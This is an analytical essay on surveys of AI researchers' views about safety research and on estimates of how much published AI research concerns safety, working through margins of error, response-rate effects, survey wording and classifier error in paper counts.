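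### How much of the change could be chance

For two separate samples, with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ among *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, the 95% interval for the change is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂).

For the change on the priority question between 2016 and 2023, the two terms under the square root are 0.49 × 0.51/167 = 0.00150 and 0.70 × 0.30/1,329 = 0.00016. The square root of their sum is 0.041, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points.

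| Period | Change in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | +19 points | 10 to 28 |
| 2022 to 2023 | +2 points | −4 to 8 |
| 2016 to 2023 | +21 points | 13 to 29 |

The rise since 2016 is far too large to be sampling error, but support could easily have stayed flat or even fallen slightly between 2022 and 2023.

About nine tenths of the uncertainty in the last row comes from the 167 answers in 2016. Even surveying every current AI researcher would make the estimate of the rise in support only slightly more precise, because nobody can enlarge the 2016 sample. If the people in that sample were unusually skeptical, true support in 2016 might have been about 55%, and the rise closer to 15 points than to 21.

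### Most of the rise came before ChatGPT

Support rose by 21 points, and 19 of those points came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2022 survey ran from June 12 to August 3, and 68% of respondents already wanted more priority for safety research.

The same timing counts against several other events as causes of the rise in support. Besides ChatGPT, Grace and colleagues mention two widely signed open letters on AI safety and the first moves by governments around the world toward regulating AI, all in the months before their 2023 survey. These events fell between the second and third rounds, when support rose by an amount indistinguishable from zero. If public events did increase researchers' support, they would have to be earlier ones.

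Support may have risen even earlier. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, conducted in the fall of 2019, 70% of the respondents who gave an opinion wanted more priority for safety research. That is 21 points higher than the 49% in 2016, with an interval from about 12 to 30 points. If the two questions are comparable, the whole shift took place in a little over three years, before OpenAI released GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first made many people outside the field take notice.

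The survey results may not be comparable, because the 2019 definition of safety research covered more ordinary engineering. If the broader wording added 10 points, AI Impacts' question would have drawn about 60% support in 2019, and 11 of the 19 points gained between 2016 and 2022 would have come by then. On that assumption, support grew fairly steadily over the six years.

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* points out that the median respondent in the 2019 survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Yet the 2019 respondents supported safety research as much as the 2022 respondents did. Either the wording of the 2019 question made support easier to give, or support has little to do with fear of extinction. The 2019 figure is therefore decent evidence that the rise in support began early, but weak evidence that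 it was complete by then. The 2022 figure comes from the same question as the 2016 one, so it shows that support rose before ChatGPT even if the 2019 figure is set aside.

### Support and forecasts moved at different times

Support for safety research may also have grown because researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner. The surveys covered both timelines and support for safety research, so the two can be compared.

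| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year by which all occupations have a 50% chance of being automatable | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Say progress in their own area sped up during their career | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
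| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Support for safety research has not tracked forecasts of AI progress. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose by 19 points, although the forecast for machines outperforming people at every task moved by only one year. The forecast then moved by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, while support hardly changed. Respondents in the later rounds also expected 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in 2016 to take longer than the 2016 respondents had expected. If anything, researchers in 2022 were less impressed by the speed of AI than those in 2016.

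AI Impacts reported in 2022 that the expected wait had fallen by about eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37. Most of that drop was simply the six years that had passed, because the forecast date had moved only from 2061 to 2059 in that early analysis (the later article gives 2060). A researcher can reasonably feel more urgency as a fixed date approaches. But it is hard to believe that this drop would turn one in five researchers into supporters of safety research when a larger one the next year, from 37 years to 24, persuaded almost nobody.

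The median chance of an extremely good outcome in the table, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, halved between 2016 and 2022, while support for safety research rose, and then stayed the same. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change. Perhaps researchers mainly became less confident that AI would turn out wonderfully by default, rather than more afraid of disaster, and began to think a good result would depend partly on safety research. This is a guess based on two quantities that each changed once, and many other things changed in those six years.

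### Whether different people were answering

Support may have risen because researchers changed their minds or because different researchers replied. AI Impacts expanded its survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but support had already risen by 19 of the 21 points by then, so the expansion can't explain most of the increase.

However, the conferences were growing fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts the papers that five major AI conferences accepted each year. The total rose from about 2,445 in 2017 to nearly 19,800 in 2025, an average of about 30% a year, and ICML's annual output grew almost eightfold. Established researchers may have published more, but much of this growth must have come from new authors. Many of those who answered in 2022 would not have been on the list in 2016.

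How different would the newcomers have to be? Suppose that three quarters of the 2022 respondents had entered the field since 2016, and that support among the remaining quarter had stayed at 49%. If *x* is the level of support among the newcomers, then

0.25 × 49 + 0.75 × *x* = 68,

which gives *x* = 74%. The newcomers would have to be 25 points more supportive than the people they joined. Even if every single respondent were new, the gap between the old field and the new one would be 19 points.

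A gap that wide between academic generations would be a bit odd, because Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how people answered another question about risk, the chance of an extremely bad outcome. It is still possible, since someone who started a doctorate in 2019 found safety workshops and papers already there and never had to decide whether the subject was respectable. Anyone with the anonymized data could check by comparing recent entrants with veterans on the priority question.

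The field's geographic mix may also have changed. In all three rounds, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, they also gave higher chances of human extinction or disempowerment. A large increase in the share of such researchers between 2016 and 2022 could have raised concern about safety. But it should also have made the overall forecast earlier, and that forecast barely changed.

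The response rate also fell, from 21% to 17% to 15%. If the people who stopped replying were mostly those with no interest in safety, support would have risen among respondents even if opinion in the field had not changed.

In 2016, 21 of every 100 people invited replied, and about 10.3 of those 21 (49%) wanted more priority for safety research. In 2022, 17 of every 100 replied. If nobody's opinion had changed, and the four fewer people who replied were all people who did not want more priority, support would have risen to 10.3/17, or 61%. The lower response rate could therefore explain much of the increase, but 61% is still 7 points short of the observed 68%.

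The assumption is also extremely unfavorable, because it puts every lost respondent on the same side. If two thirds of them had been on that side, which is more realistic, support would have reached only about 53%. Falling participation may have added a few points to the rise, but it could explain most of the rise only in combination with something else, such as supporters of safety research becoming more eager to take part.

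### Whether "safety" came to mean more

Respondents may also have had different things in mind in 2016 and 2022. In 2016 many researchers associated "AI safety" with distant scenarios about superintelligence. Over the next few years AI systems began to do visible harm. In March 2018, for example, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. By 2022 a researcher with no interest in superintelligence had good reason to want more research on preventing such accidents, and could answer "more" for that reason.

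The 2023 experiment with an added example about bias is of limited help in testing whether the meaning had widened, because AI Impacts ran no such experiment in 2016. If the same example had raised support in 2016 but not in 2023, that would have been good evidence of widening.

The Russell questions are a better test because they concern one specific argument and don't depend on the word "safety". Researchers' ratings of the importance, difficulty and present value of Russell's problem all rose, which would not be expected if they had only begun to use "safety" for a wider range of work. The share who considered the problem at least moderately important rose by nearly 20 points between 2016 and 2023, almost as much as support on the priority question did.

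A defender of this explanation could reply that Russell's argument has also acquired everyday examples. By 2022, a respondent could read "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and think of a recommender system that maximizes clicks. That is a fair point, but someone who now sees a real and important problem where they used to see a thought experiment has changed their mind about Russell's argument, even if they still don't expect machines to take over.

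### Changes of mind

Some researchers may have changed their minds between 2016 and 2022, and new ones may have arrived with different views. Both are plausible sources of the rise in support, but comparisons between separate groups of respondents can't show how much each contributed. Falling response rates and a wider meaning of "safety" are unlikely to explain the whole rise, and changed venues and the events of 2023 don't explain it.

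Separating them would require asking the same people twice. The 2019 survey nearly made this possible, since Zhang and colleagues invited some participants from the 2016 survey as well as more recent authors. Repeating the original priority question word for word would have shown whether individuals had changed their views, but the new survey defined safety research differently, which makes any such comparison ambiguous.

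On the present-value question, respondents in 2022 rated work on Russell's problem as more valuable than those in 2016 had, even though the forecast date for machines that could do everything had barely moved. Since the problem did not seem much closer, perhaps the work had started to look more useful. In 2016 a skeptic could say that there was nothing to experiment on. By 2022 researchers had large language models that gave fluent but false answers, and they could test ways of making such models do what people wanted. AI Impacts did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this explanation is speculation.

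A field's opinion can also shift without much argument. A researcher in 2016 who privately thought safety research deserved more attention might have hesitated to say so if colleagues treated it as science fiction. Anonymity should have limited this, but people often take their sense of what is reasonable from those around them. Once enough respected researchers had taken up the subject, it became easy to answer that it deserved more attention.

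### More than a larger amount

The priority question asks whether safety research should be prioritized more or less than it is now, so growth in safety research should itself change the answers. Suppose ten researchers have different ideal levels of safety research, from 1 unit to 10. If society currently supplies 5 units, the five researchers with higher ideals will answer "more". If society then supplies 8 units and nobody's ideal changes, only two will.

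For seven of the ten to answer "more" at 8 units, at least five of them must have raised their ideals. If ideals stay the same, growth in safety research should reduce the percentage who want more, because people with modest ideals become satisfied. Safety research has grown considerably since 2016, yet the percentage rose from 49% to 70%. Taken at face value, this means that the amount of safety research respondents want has grown faster than the amount being done, and that the rise in the percentage understates how much their ideals have changed.

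Respondents may think of priority as a share of all AI research rather than as a quantity, which could weaken this conclusion. The number of papers at the conferences covered in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* grew eightfold between 2017 and 2025, and safety research could have grown as much without increasing its share. In that case, "more than now" would be no stronger a demand at the end of the period than at the beginning.

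Growth in safety research also can't satisfy respondents who haven't noticed it. But few can have missed the open letters and political attention of 2023. If those events convinced respondents that society had started to take safety seriously, they were asking for more than a higher starting level in the last round. Researchers may therefore have wanted safety to get more priority than they did in the round before, even though the results were almost identical, at 68% and 70%.

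If support for "more" falls in later surveys, it might mean that researchers have lost interest, or that they think society has done enough.

### The 2024 survey

In October 2025 AI Impacts described the results of its 2024 survey as "coming soon". AI Impacts has now announced them, with answers from 1,580 researchers. (The announcement calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That must be left over from the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents.)

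The announcement says the survey covers the pace of AI progress and the nature and impacts of advanced systems, but gives no figure for the priority question. The headline, which includes the words "unsafe" and "sooner than we thought", suggests that forecasts moved earlier again. Neither phrase shows that support for safety research also rose. Forecasts and support moved separately in both earlier intervals, and the median chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% throughout the period when support grew most.

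A small difference from 2023 would also be weak evidence of a change in opinion. If AI Impacts assigned the priority question to the same fraction of respondents as before, about 760 people answered it, and the margin of error on the change from 2023 would be about 4 points. Any result between 66% and 74% would therefore be consistent with no change.

### A majority for slowing down

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), an article in Digital Journal, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI systems. The article's summary does not name the survey or mention any question about safety research.

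The closest earlier figure is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where 35% of respondents chose a slower rate of progress, including 5% who chose "much slower". With 675 answers, the margin of error on the 35% is under 4 points, so a majority in 2026 would be a big increase if the two results were comparable.

There are several reasons to doubt that they are. The AI Impacts survey let respondents choose faster or slower rates of progress, but not a complete stop. A researcher who wants to slow the few companies at the frontier but welcomes faster progress in medical imaging or weather forecasting could also answer the two questions in opposite ways. The surveys may also have sampled different groups of researchers, and a majority for slowing down is much more likely among safety specialists than among people who publish at general conferences.

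Timing may also have mattered. In a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin wrote that a series of incidents and stark warnings had moved the risk of self-improving AI to the center of public debate. Researchers surveyed soon afterwards may have been reacting to the news, and such reactions can fade. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. That year was also eventful, and researchers' forecasts moved much earlier, but their expectations became less extreme and their support for safety research did not clearly change.

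Unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners some time before the new result, which Sandle presents as a sign of that spread. Nearly half of the conference authors who answered in 2016 wanted more priority for safety research, and over a third of those who answered in 2023 preferred slower progress.

Support for slowing down is also a poor measure of how much priority researchers think safety research should get. Many respondents in 2023 wanted more safety research but did not choose slower progress. If they came to support a slowdown, the share wanting more safety research could stay the same. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* connect the two by arguing that society may need to "buy time" to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Someone who wants to stop frontier development altogether may instead believe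 that safety research will never catch up, however much priority it gets.

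## Agreeing that a risk matters and naming it as the main worry

The 70% of respondents who said in 2023 that safety research should get more priority may not worry much about the dangers that alignment researchers study. The following summer, a team at University College London asked a different group of AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% named existential risk.

These results measure two different things, endorsement and salience. Endorsement is agreeing, when a survey asks, that a problem matters or deserves more work. Salience is how readily a concern comes to mind when people aren't given a list. For example, a homeowner whose main worry is damp or the mortgage may also want the town to spend more on its fire service.

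### What open and closed questions record

A closed question gives respondents a fixed set of answers. Because it names the problem, nobody forgets to mention it, but respondents may agree that it matters even if they have never thought about it before. An open question lets respondents answer in their own words. Their answers show what they think of without prompting, but if the question allows only one answer, their second and third concerns go unrecorded.

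The London survey included both kinds of question, so it shows how much the same people's answers can differ between the two. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% of respondents selected misinformation and fake news as a concern, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% increased cybercrime. When respondents had to name their main worry, 8.8% gave an answer about misinformation and 4.0% about privacy. At least two thirds of respondents therefore considered misinformation a concern but did not name it as their main one.

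The share for misinformation was about nine times as high in the closed question as in the open one, and the share for privacy was about 16 times as high. Because this ratio varies by risk, nobody can calculate the share who consider existential risk a serious concern from the 3% who named it.

Closed lists also let people endorse many risks at once. In 2023 AI Impacts showed respondents eleven scenarios. Each one deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, according to at least a third of respondents, so the average respondent must have put more than three in that category.

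### How the London team found its respondents

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey in June and July 2024. Of these, 5,318 completed it, and the team analyzed the answers of 4,260, who worked in more than 90 countries. About 71% had a doctorate, and more than 75% worked in universities.

AI Impacts reports a response rate of 4%, which matches the 4,260 analyzed surveys divided by the number of invitations. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6%, presumably because it left out invitations that never arrived or counted people who answered only some questions. Both rates are well below the 15% AI Impacts got in 2023.

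AI Impacts also objects that the London team was not transparent about how it chose whom to invite, does not appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and excluded 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts runs the best-known rival survey, so it isn't neutral, but these complaints are reasonable. O'Donovan and colleagues themselves assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply.

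The exclusions can't have hidden a majority. The open question drew 3,718 answers, of which about 126 named existential risk. Even if all 1,058 people whose surveys the team excluded had named it too, which is absurd, the share would be

(126 + 1,058) / (3,718 + 1,058) = 25%.

Non-response is harder to assess. Nobody has checked whether people who worry about extinction are more willing than others to answer a survey about AI, but they probably are, in which case the true share would be even lower than 3%.

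### What researchers named

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team first tried automated methods of sorting the answers but eventually switched to hand coding, in which people read every answer and label it by topic. Ananya Karanam of the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, who did most of the coding, describes this process in an article on the Responsible AI UK website.

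| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy; performance; regulation; alignment and control | 4.0% each |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Inequality; systems that nobody can explain | 3.8% each |
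| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Existential risk ranked 16th out of 50 labels. Its share has a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so chance could have moved it a few places but not near the top.

The coding is a bigger source of uncertainty. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. In one published example, a respondent called AI "a powerful tool which can be misused in the wrong hands". The team coded this as misuse, although "the wrong hands" suggests someone with bad intentions, which would make it malicious use. The shares for all 50 labels add up to about 137%, so many answers must have received more than one label.

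Where existential risk ranks depends partly on how finely the coders divided related topics. They might have put a fear of losing control of a powerful system under existential risk (3.4%), alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) or human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these make up at most 12% of answers, and less if some answers carried two of the labels, so a single category combining them could have ranked first.

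But if those categories are merged, the ones about how people use AI should be merged too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worries about what people do with AI would still be about twice as common as worries about losing control of it. Karanam herself warns that "the 3% figure doesn't tell the full story", partly because the group worried about alignment or control was larger.

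Most researchers who expected very capable AI did not name existential risk as their main worry. About 51% of respondents agreed that AGI, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Of these, 5% mentioned a worry about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. The second group was much more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). Researchers who think companies are promising something they can't deliver have good reason to worry about hype instead.

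### Profiles of risk and benefit

A person's main worry also doesn't show how they weigh AI's risks against its benefits. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022), a dissertation at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, addresses this more directly with a survey. Bao searched a database of scientific papers for US-based authors who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020, and contacted 29,655 of them in March and April 2022, offering no payment. About 8% (2,352) took part, and Bao analyzed responses from the 2,199 who worked on AI in relevant fields.

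Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad consequences. The analysis used four benefits (a stronger economy, greater national security, better health and help in fighting terrorism) and four risks (greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs). The four risks did not include extinction or a failure of alignment.

Bao then sorted the respondents by latent class analysis. This method assumes that a sample is a mixture of a few hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers, and estimates each group's pattern and size from the data. Latent profile analysis does the same with numerical scores instead of categories.

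The last column of the table gives each group's average agreement, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the statement that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks.

| Group | Size | Expected benefits | Expected risks | Speed over protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | High | High | 2.29 |
| Supportive | 23% | High | Low to medium | 2.70 |
| Skeptical | 21% | Low to medium | High | 1.83 |
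| Leaning ambiguous | 9% | Medium | Medium | 2.35 |
| Leaning indifferent | 6% | Low to medium | Low to medium | 2.38 |

"Skeptical" here means doubtful about the benefits of AI. These respondents took its risks very seriously, unlike the skeptics who reject Russell's argument.

The group sizes are rough. O'Donovan and colleagues also give the sizes from a 2025 journal article on the survey by Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard: 40.9% ambivalent, 28.8% ambiguous, 20.6% positive, 9.5% skeptical and 0.2% indifferent. The ambivalent group is almost the same size in both analyses, but the skeptical group is less than half as large in the article, about one in ten AI scientists rather than one in five. The share of skeptics evidently depends on choices made in the analysis. It is safer to rely on the finding common to both analyses, that the largest group expected AI to do a lot of good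 and a lot of harm.

That result helps explain how researchers can be optimistic about AI and still want more safety research. In the London survey, 54% of respondents thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Bao's ambivalent scientists could say that AI has more benefits than risks while still expecting serious harm, so the survey doesn't establish that most researchers are relaxed about AI.

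Scientists who expected less harm were also cautious. All five averages in the last column, including the supportive group's, are below the midpoint of 3. Respondents as a whole tended to disagree that existing regulation of AI applications is sufficient (average 2.24) and strongly agreed that there will be unintended consequences (4.30). These statements concern regulation and protection in general, so the responses are only indirect evidence about safety research. But they show that people can endorse protection against risks without being especially worried about them.

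### Who should answer for the risks

If researchers mostly worry about how other people use AI, they might also think that preventing harm is someone else's job. The survey evidence on this is mixed. About two thirds of the London respondents thought that whoever builds an AI system should be accountable for what it does in the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, since technology developers have often found it easy to pass responsibility on to users.

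Bao's respondents were less willing to accept a similar statement, that scientists are responsible for how other people use their discoveries. Their average agreement was 2.79 out of 5, slightly below the midpoint. They agreed more (3.67) that a discovery is neither good nor bad in itself and that only its use matters.

The difference may come from the wording. A company that sells a chatbot creates an AI system, while a doctoral student who publishes a faster training method makes a discovery. Many academics could hold the company responsible for what its chatbot does but feel little responsibility for what others build with their methods. Since most of the London respondents worked in universities, some of the two thirds may have been assigning responsibility to companies rather than themselves.

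Researchers and the public also differ on responsibility for the safe use of AI, according to *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the London survey. A majority of the researchers also thought that the technology industry has too much influence over AI research priorities. Someone with that opinion might want more safety research and believe that companies, not academics, decide whether it happens.

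Four in ten of the London respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed.

### How 3% and 70% can both be true

Suppose a researcher scores their worries out of 10, giving misinformation 8, lost jobs 7 and existential risk 6, and wants more research on anything that scores above 5. If asked for their main worry, they would name only misinformation, even though they would support more research on all three risks if asked about each one separately.

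The same thing can happen across a whole population. The following table divides 1,000 imaginary researchers by their main worry and shows how many in each group want society to prioritize safety research more.

| Main worry | Researchers | Want more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 30 | 30 |
| Malicious use or misuse | 200 | 160 |
| Misinformation | 90 | 65 |
| Jobs | 70 | 45 |
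| Anything else, or nothing | 610 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |

Only 3% of respondents name existential risk as their main worry, and 70% want more safety research. The first figure puts almost no limit on the second. Out of every 1,000 respondents, 30 name existential risk. If all 30 want more safety research, 670 of the other 970, or 69%, must also want it for the total to reach 70%. Support among those 970 could be anywhere from zero to 100% without changing the share who name existential risk.

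People whose main worry isn't existential risk could still want more safety research. Some might consider existential risk a serious but lesser worry, like the researcher with the three scores. Others might never think about existential risk, and want safety research because it deals with their main worry. For example, work on detecting fake videos or stopping criminals from using a model could count as safety research under AI Impacts' definition.

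The second reason probably explains much of the 70%, because many of the worries that researchers named are risks of this kind. But fake videos and similar risks are unlikely to be the only reason researchers want more safety research, since the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The example shows that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't show that one population holds both views. The surveys took place about nine months apart and invited different people. To find out how the views overlap, a survey would have to ask the same researchers both questions, starting with their main worry so that the question about the priority of safety research couldn't influence their answer.

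### Whether researchers' concerns are ordinary

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers are much more "normal" than public debate makes them appear. Their respondents mostly shared everyone else's worries, while a few powerful people dominate the discussion with extreme promises and threats. The team recommends that policymakers and researchers work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

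Only 3% of researchers named extinction as their main worry, far fewer than the headlines might suggest, and even the most generous grouping of related answers reaches only 12%. Some respondents rejected the idea outright. One wrote that they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, but about how people use much less capable systems for their own benefit.

The recommendation doesn't follow as easily, because people asked for their single biggest worry tend to name harms they see often over harms they think are severe but unlikely. A researcher who comes across fake news every day and puts the chance of extinction at 5% could name fake news without hesitation and still think the extinction risk needs a great deal of study. The number of people who name a danger first is therefore a poor guide to how large it is or how much useful work remains to be done on it.

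A defender of the London team could reply that time and money are limited, and that if 97% of researchers put something else first, a government that devotes most of its attention to extinction is not following the field's concerns. That is a fair criticism of how such a government divides its attention, but it is not a reason to stop studying future risks altogether. The answers to the priority question suggest that few researchers would want that.

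The 3% may also be out of date, because how readily a risk comes to mind depends on what people have recently read and discussed. The London team collected its answers before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, arrived. In September 2026, leading AI figures backed an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term".

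Existential risk would probably rank higher than 16th if the team asked its open question again now. Sandle reported that a majority supported slowing down, but this can't settle the matter, because a person can support a slowdown to protect jobs or elections without ever thinking of extinction.

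## How much AI research is about safety

Most AI researchers say society should prioritize safety research more, but only a small share of what they publish is about safety. Estimates of that share range from under 1% to about 18%, mainly because they measure different things.

The share of AI papers that are about safety depends on which body of papers a researcher examines and which of those papers they count as safety research. Either choice can make the share several times larger or smaller.

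### One set of papers under two definitions

The table below describes an imaginary conference in two successive years. A narrow definition of safety covers only the alignment of advanced systems. A broad one adds robustness (coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), fairness, privacy and interpretability.

| Main topic | Papers in year 1 | Papers in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of advanced systems | 10 | 40 |
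| Robustness | 30 | 35 |
| Fairness | 20 | 20 |
| Privacy | 25 | 25 |
| Interpretability | 15 | 20 |
| Everything else | 900 | 1,860 |
| **Narrow safety share** | **1%** | **2%** |
| **Broad safety share** | **10%** | **7%** |

In year 1 the broad share is ten times the narrow one. By year 2 the conference has doubled in size and the two shares have moved in opposite directions. Two people could count correctly and still disagree about whether safety research is growing faster or slower than the field, depending on which share they used.

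Published definitions also vary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks from the most capable systems, and left out the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental issues that the first edition had covered. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "responsible AI", which includes saving energy and water. A paper on training models when the electricity supply is cleanest would count as responsible AI, though few people would call it safety research.

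The sorting itself also introduces errors. Most counts rely on keywords or a classifier, a program that assigns texts to categories. Suppose the true safety share is *s*, and the classifier finds a fraction *r* of the safety papers but wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others. The measured share is then

*r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*).

In year 1, the narrow share is 1%. When safety papers are this rare, even a low error rate on other papers can produce more false positives than there are safety papers. A classifier that finds 90% of the alignment papers and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would give a share of 0.9 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.9%, almost three times the true figure.

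### The figure of 2%

The often-quoted figure that about 2% of AI research concerns safety comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. Its *The state of global AI research* gives a total of about 1.2 million AI articles for the same years. Those rounded totals give 2.5%, so "2%" is a little low. Both counts cover only public work with an English title or abstract.

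ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, bias and alignment with human values. It leaves out most privacy research, general improvements in accuracy, and polls of researchers, so articles about the AI Impacts surveys would not count. The definition is deliberately broad, and ETO warns that someone with a narrower idea of safety may have different research in mind.

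According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them using the same written definition, and their judgments matched the staff's 75% of the time. The team then trained a classifier. In a test, 73% of the articles it flagged were about safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles.

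These two kinds of error nearly cancel out, since multiplying a count by 0.73 and dividing it by 0.80 lowers it by only about 9%. However, the published accuracy scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety, compared with a few percent of all AI research. When a topic is rarer, wrongly labeled articles usually make up a larger share of the articles a classifier assigns to it, so the true share under ETO's definition may be lower than 2%.

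The single percentage is an average over six years, so it also doesn't show that safety's share of AI research was rising. Annual output of safety articles grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, to 4.15 times its starting level, while AI research as a whole grew by 121%, to 2.21 times. Safety's share therefore grew by a factor of 4.15/2.21, or about 1.9.

The update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. It finds that safety research grew 312% and again made up about 2% of AI articles. It also reports that safety articles had an average of 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Weighting articles by citations would raise the safety share from 2% to 3.5%.

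More recent figures suggest a slightly higher share. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles in total. Safety would then be about 2.8% of AI research. Over those years, safety output grew by 66% among American authors and by 365% among Chinese authors.

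### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

Journals and preprint servers publish a lot of AI work by people who would never be invited to take the AI Impacts survey, so conference papers are a closer measure of what the survey's respondents work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, excluding NeurIPS and ICML for 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general and five cover language. The other three, AIES, FAccT and SaTML, specialize in ethics, fairness or security.

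They searched for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias" and "surveillance technology". They then used a language model to classify whether the main topic of each match was safety or ethics.

| Stage | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Contained at least one keyword | 11,831 | 11.6% |
| Passed the language model | 6,442 | 6.3% |
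| Only safety keywords | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Only ethics keywords | 2,959 | 2.9% |
| Keywords from both lists | 609 | 0.6% |

The keyword search alone would have given an estimate of safety and ethics research almost twice as high. The second step was necessary because some of the search terms, such as "validation" and "transparency", also appear in papers on unrelated subjects. Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of the language model's decisions by hand, and each of the two annotators agreed with more than 90% of them. The model could not recover papers that the keyword search had missed. In a separate test, the search missed 9% of safety papers and 20% of ethics papers.

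The study used a language model to choose which papers to keep, but sorted them into groups by keywords alone. A paper that uses interpretability to find gender bias in a hiring system would count as mixed, while another paper on the same system would count as pure safety if the only keyword it mentioned was "interpretability".

The combined share of safety and ethics also depends on which conferences are included, and falls from 6.3% to 4.9% without AIES, FAccT and SaTML. These three supplied only 1.6% of the papers but 23% of those that passed both filters. Margaret Mitchell criticized the AI Impacts survey for leaving out two of the three.

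Roytburg and Miller chart the growth of both groups but give no yearly totals.

### Growth at the largest conferences

A 2026 forum post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives yearly totals and covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four categories: AI safety, which focuses on misalignment and the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

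| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2% figure is therefore several years out of date as an estimate of the current safety share at the main conferences. From 2019 to 2022 the share averaged 0.7%, well below ETO's figure for roughly the same period, as expected with a narrower definition of safety. By 2026 the share at these conferences under the narrower definition was about three times ETO's latest broad share for AI research in general.

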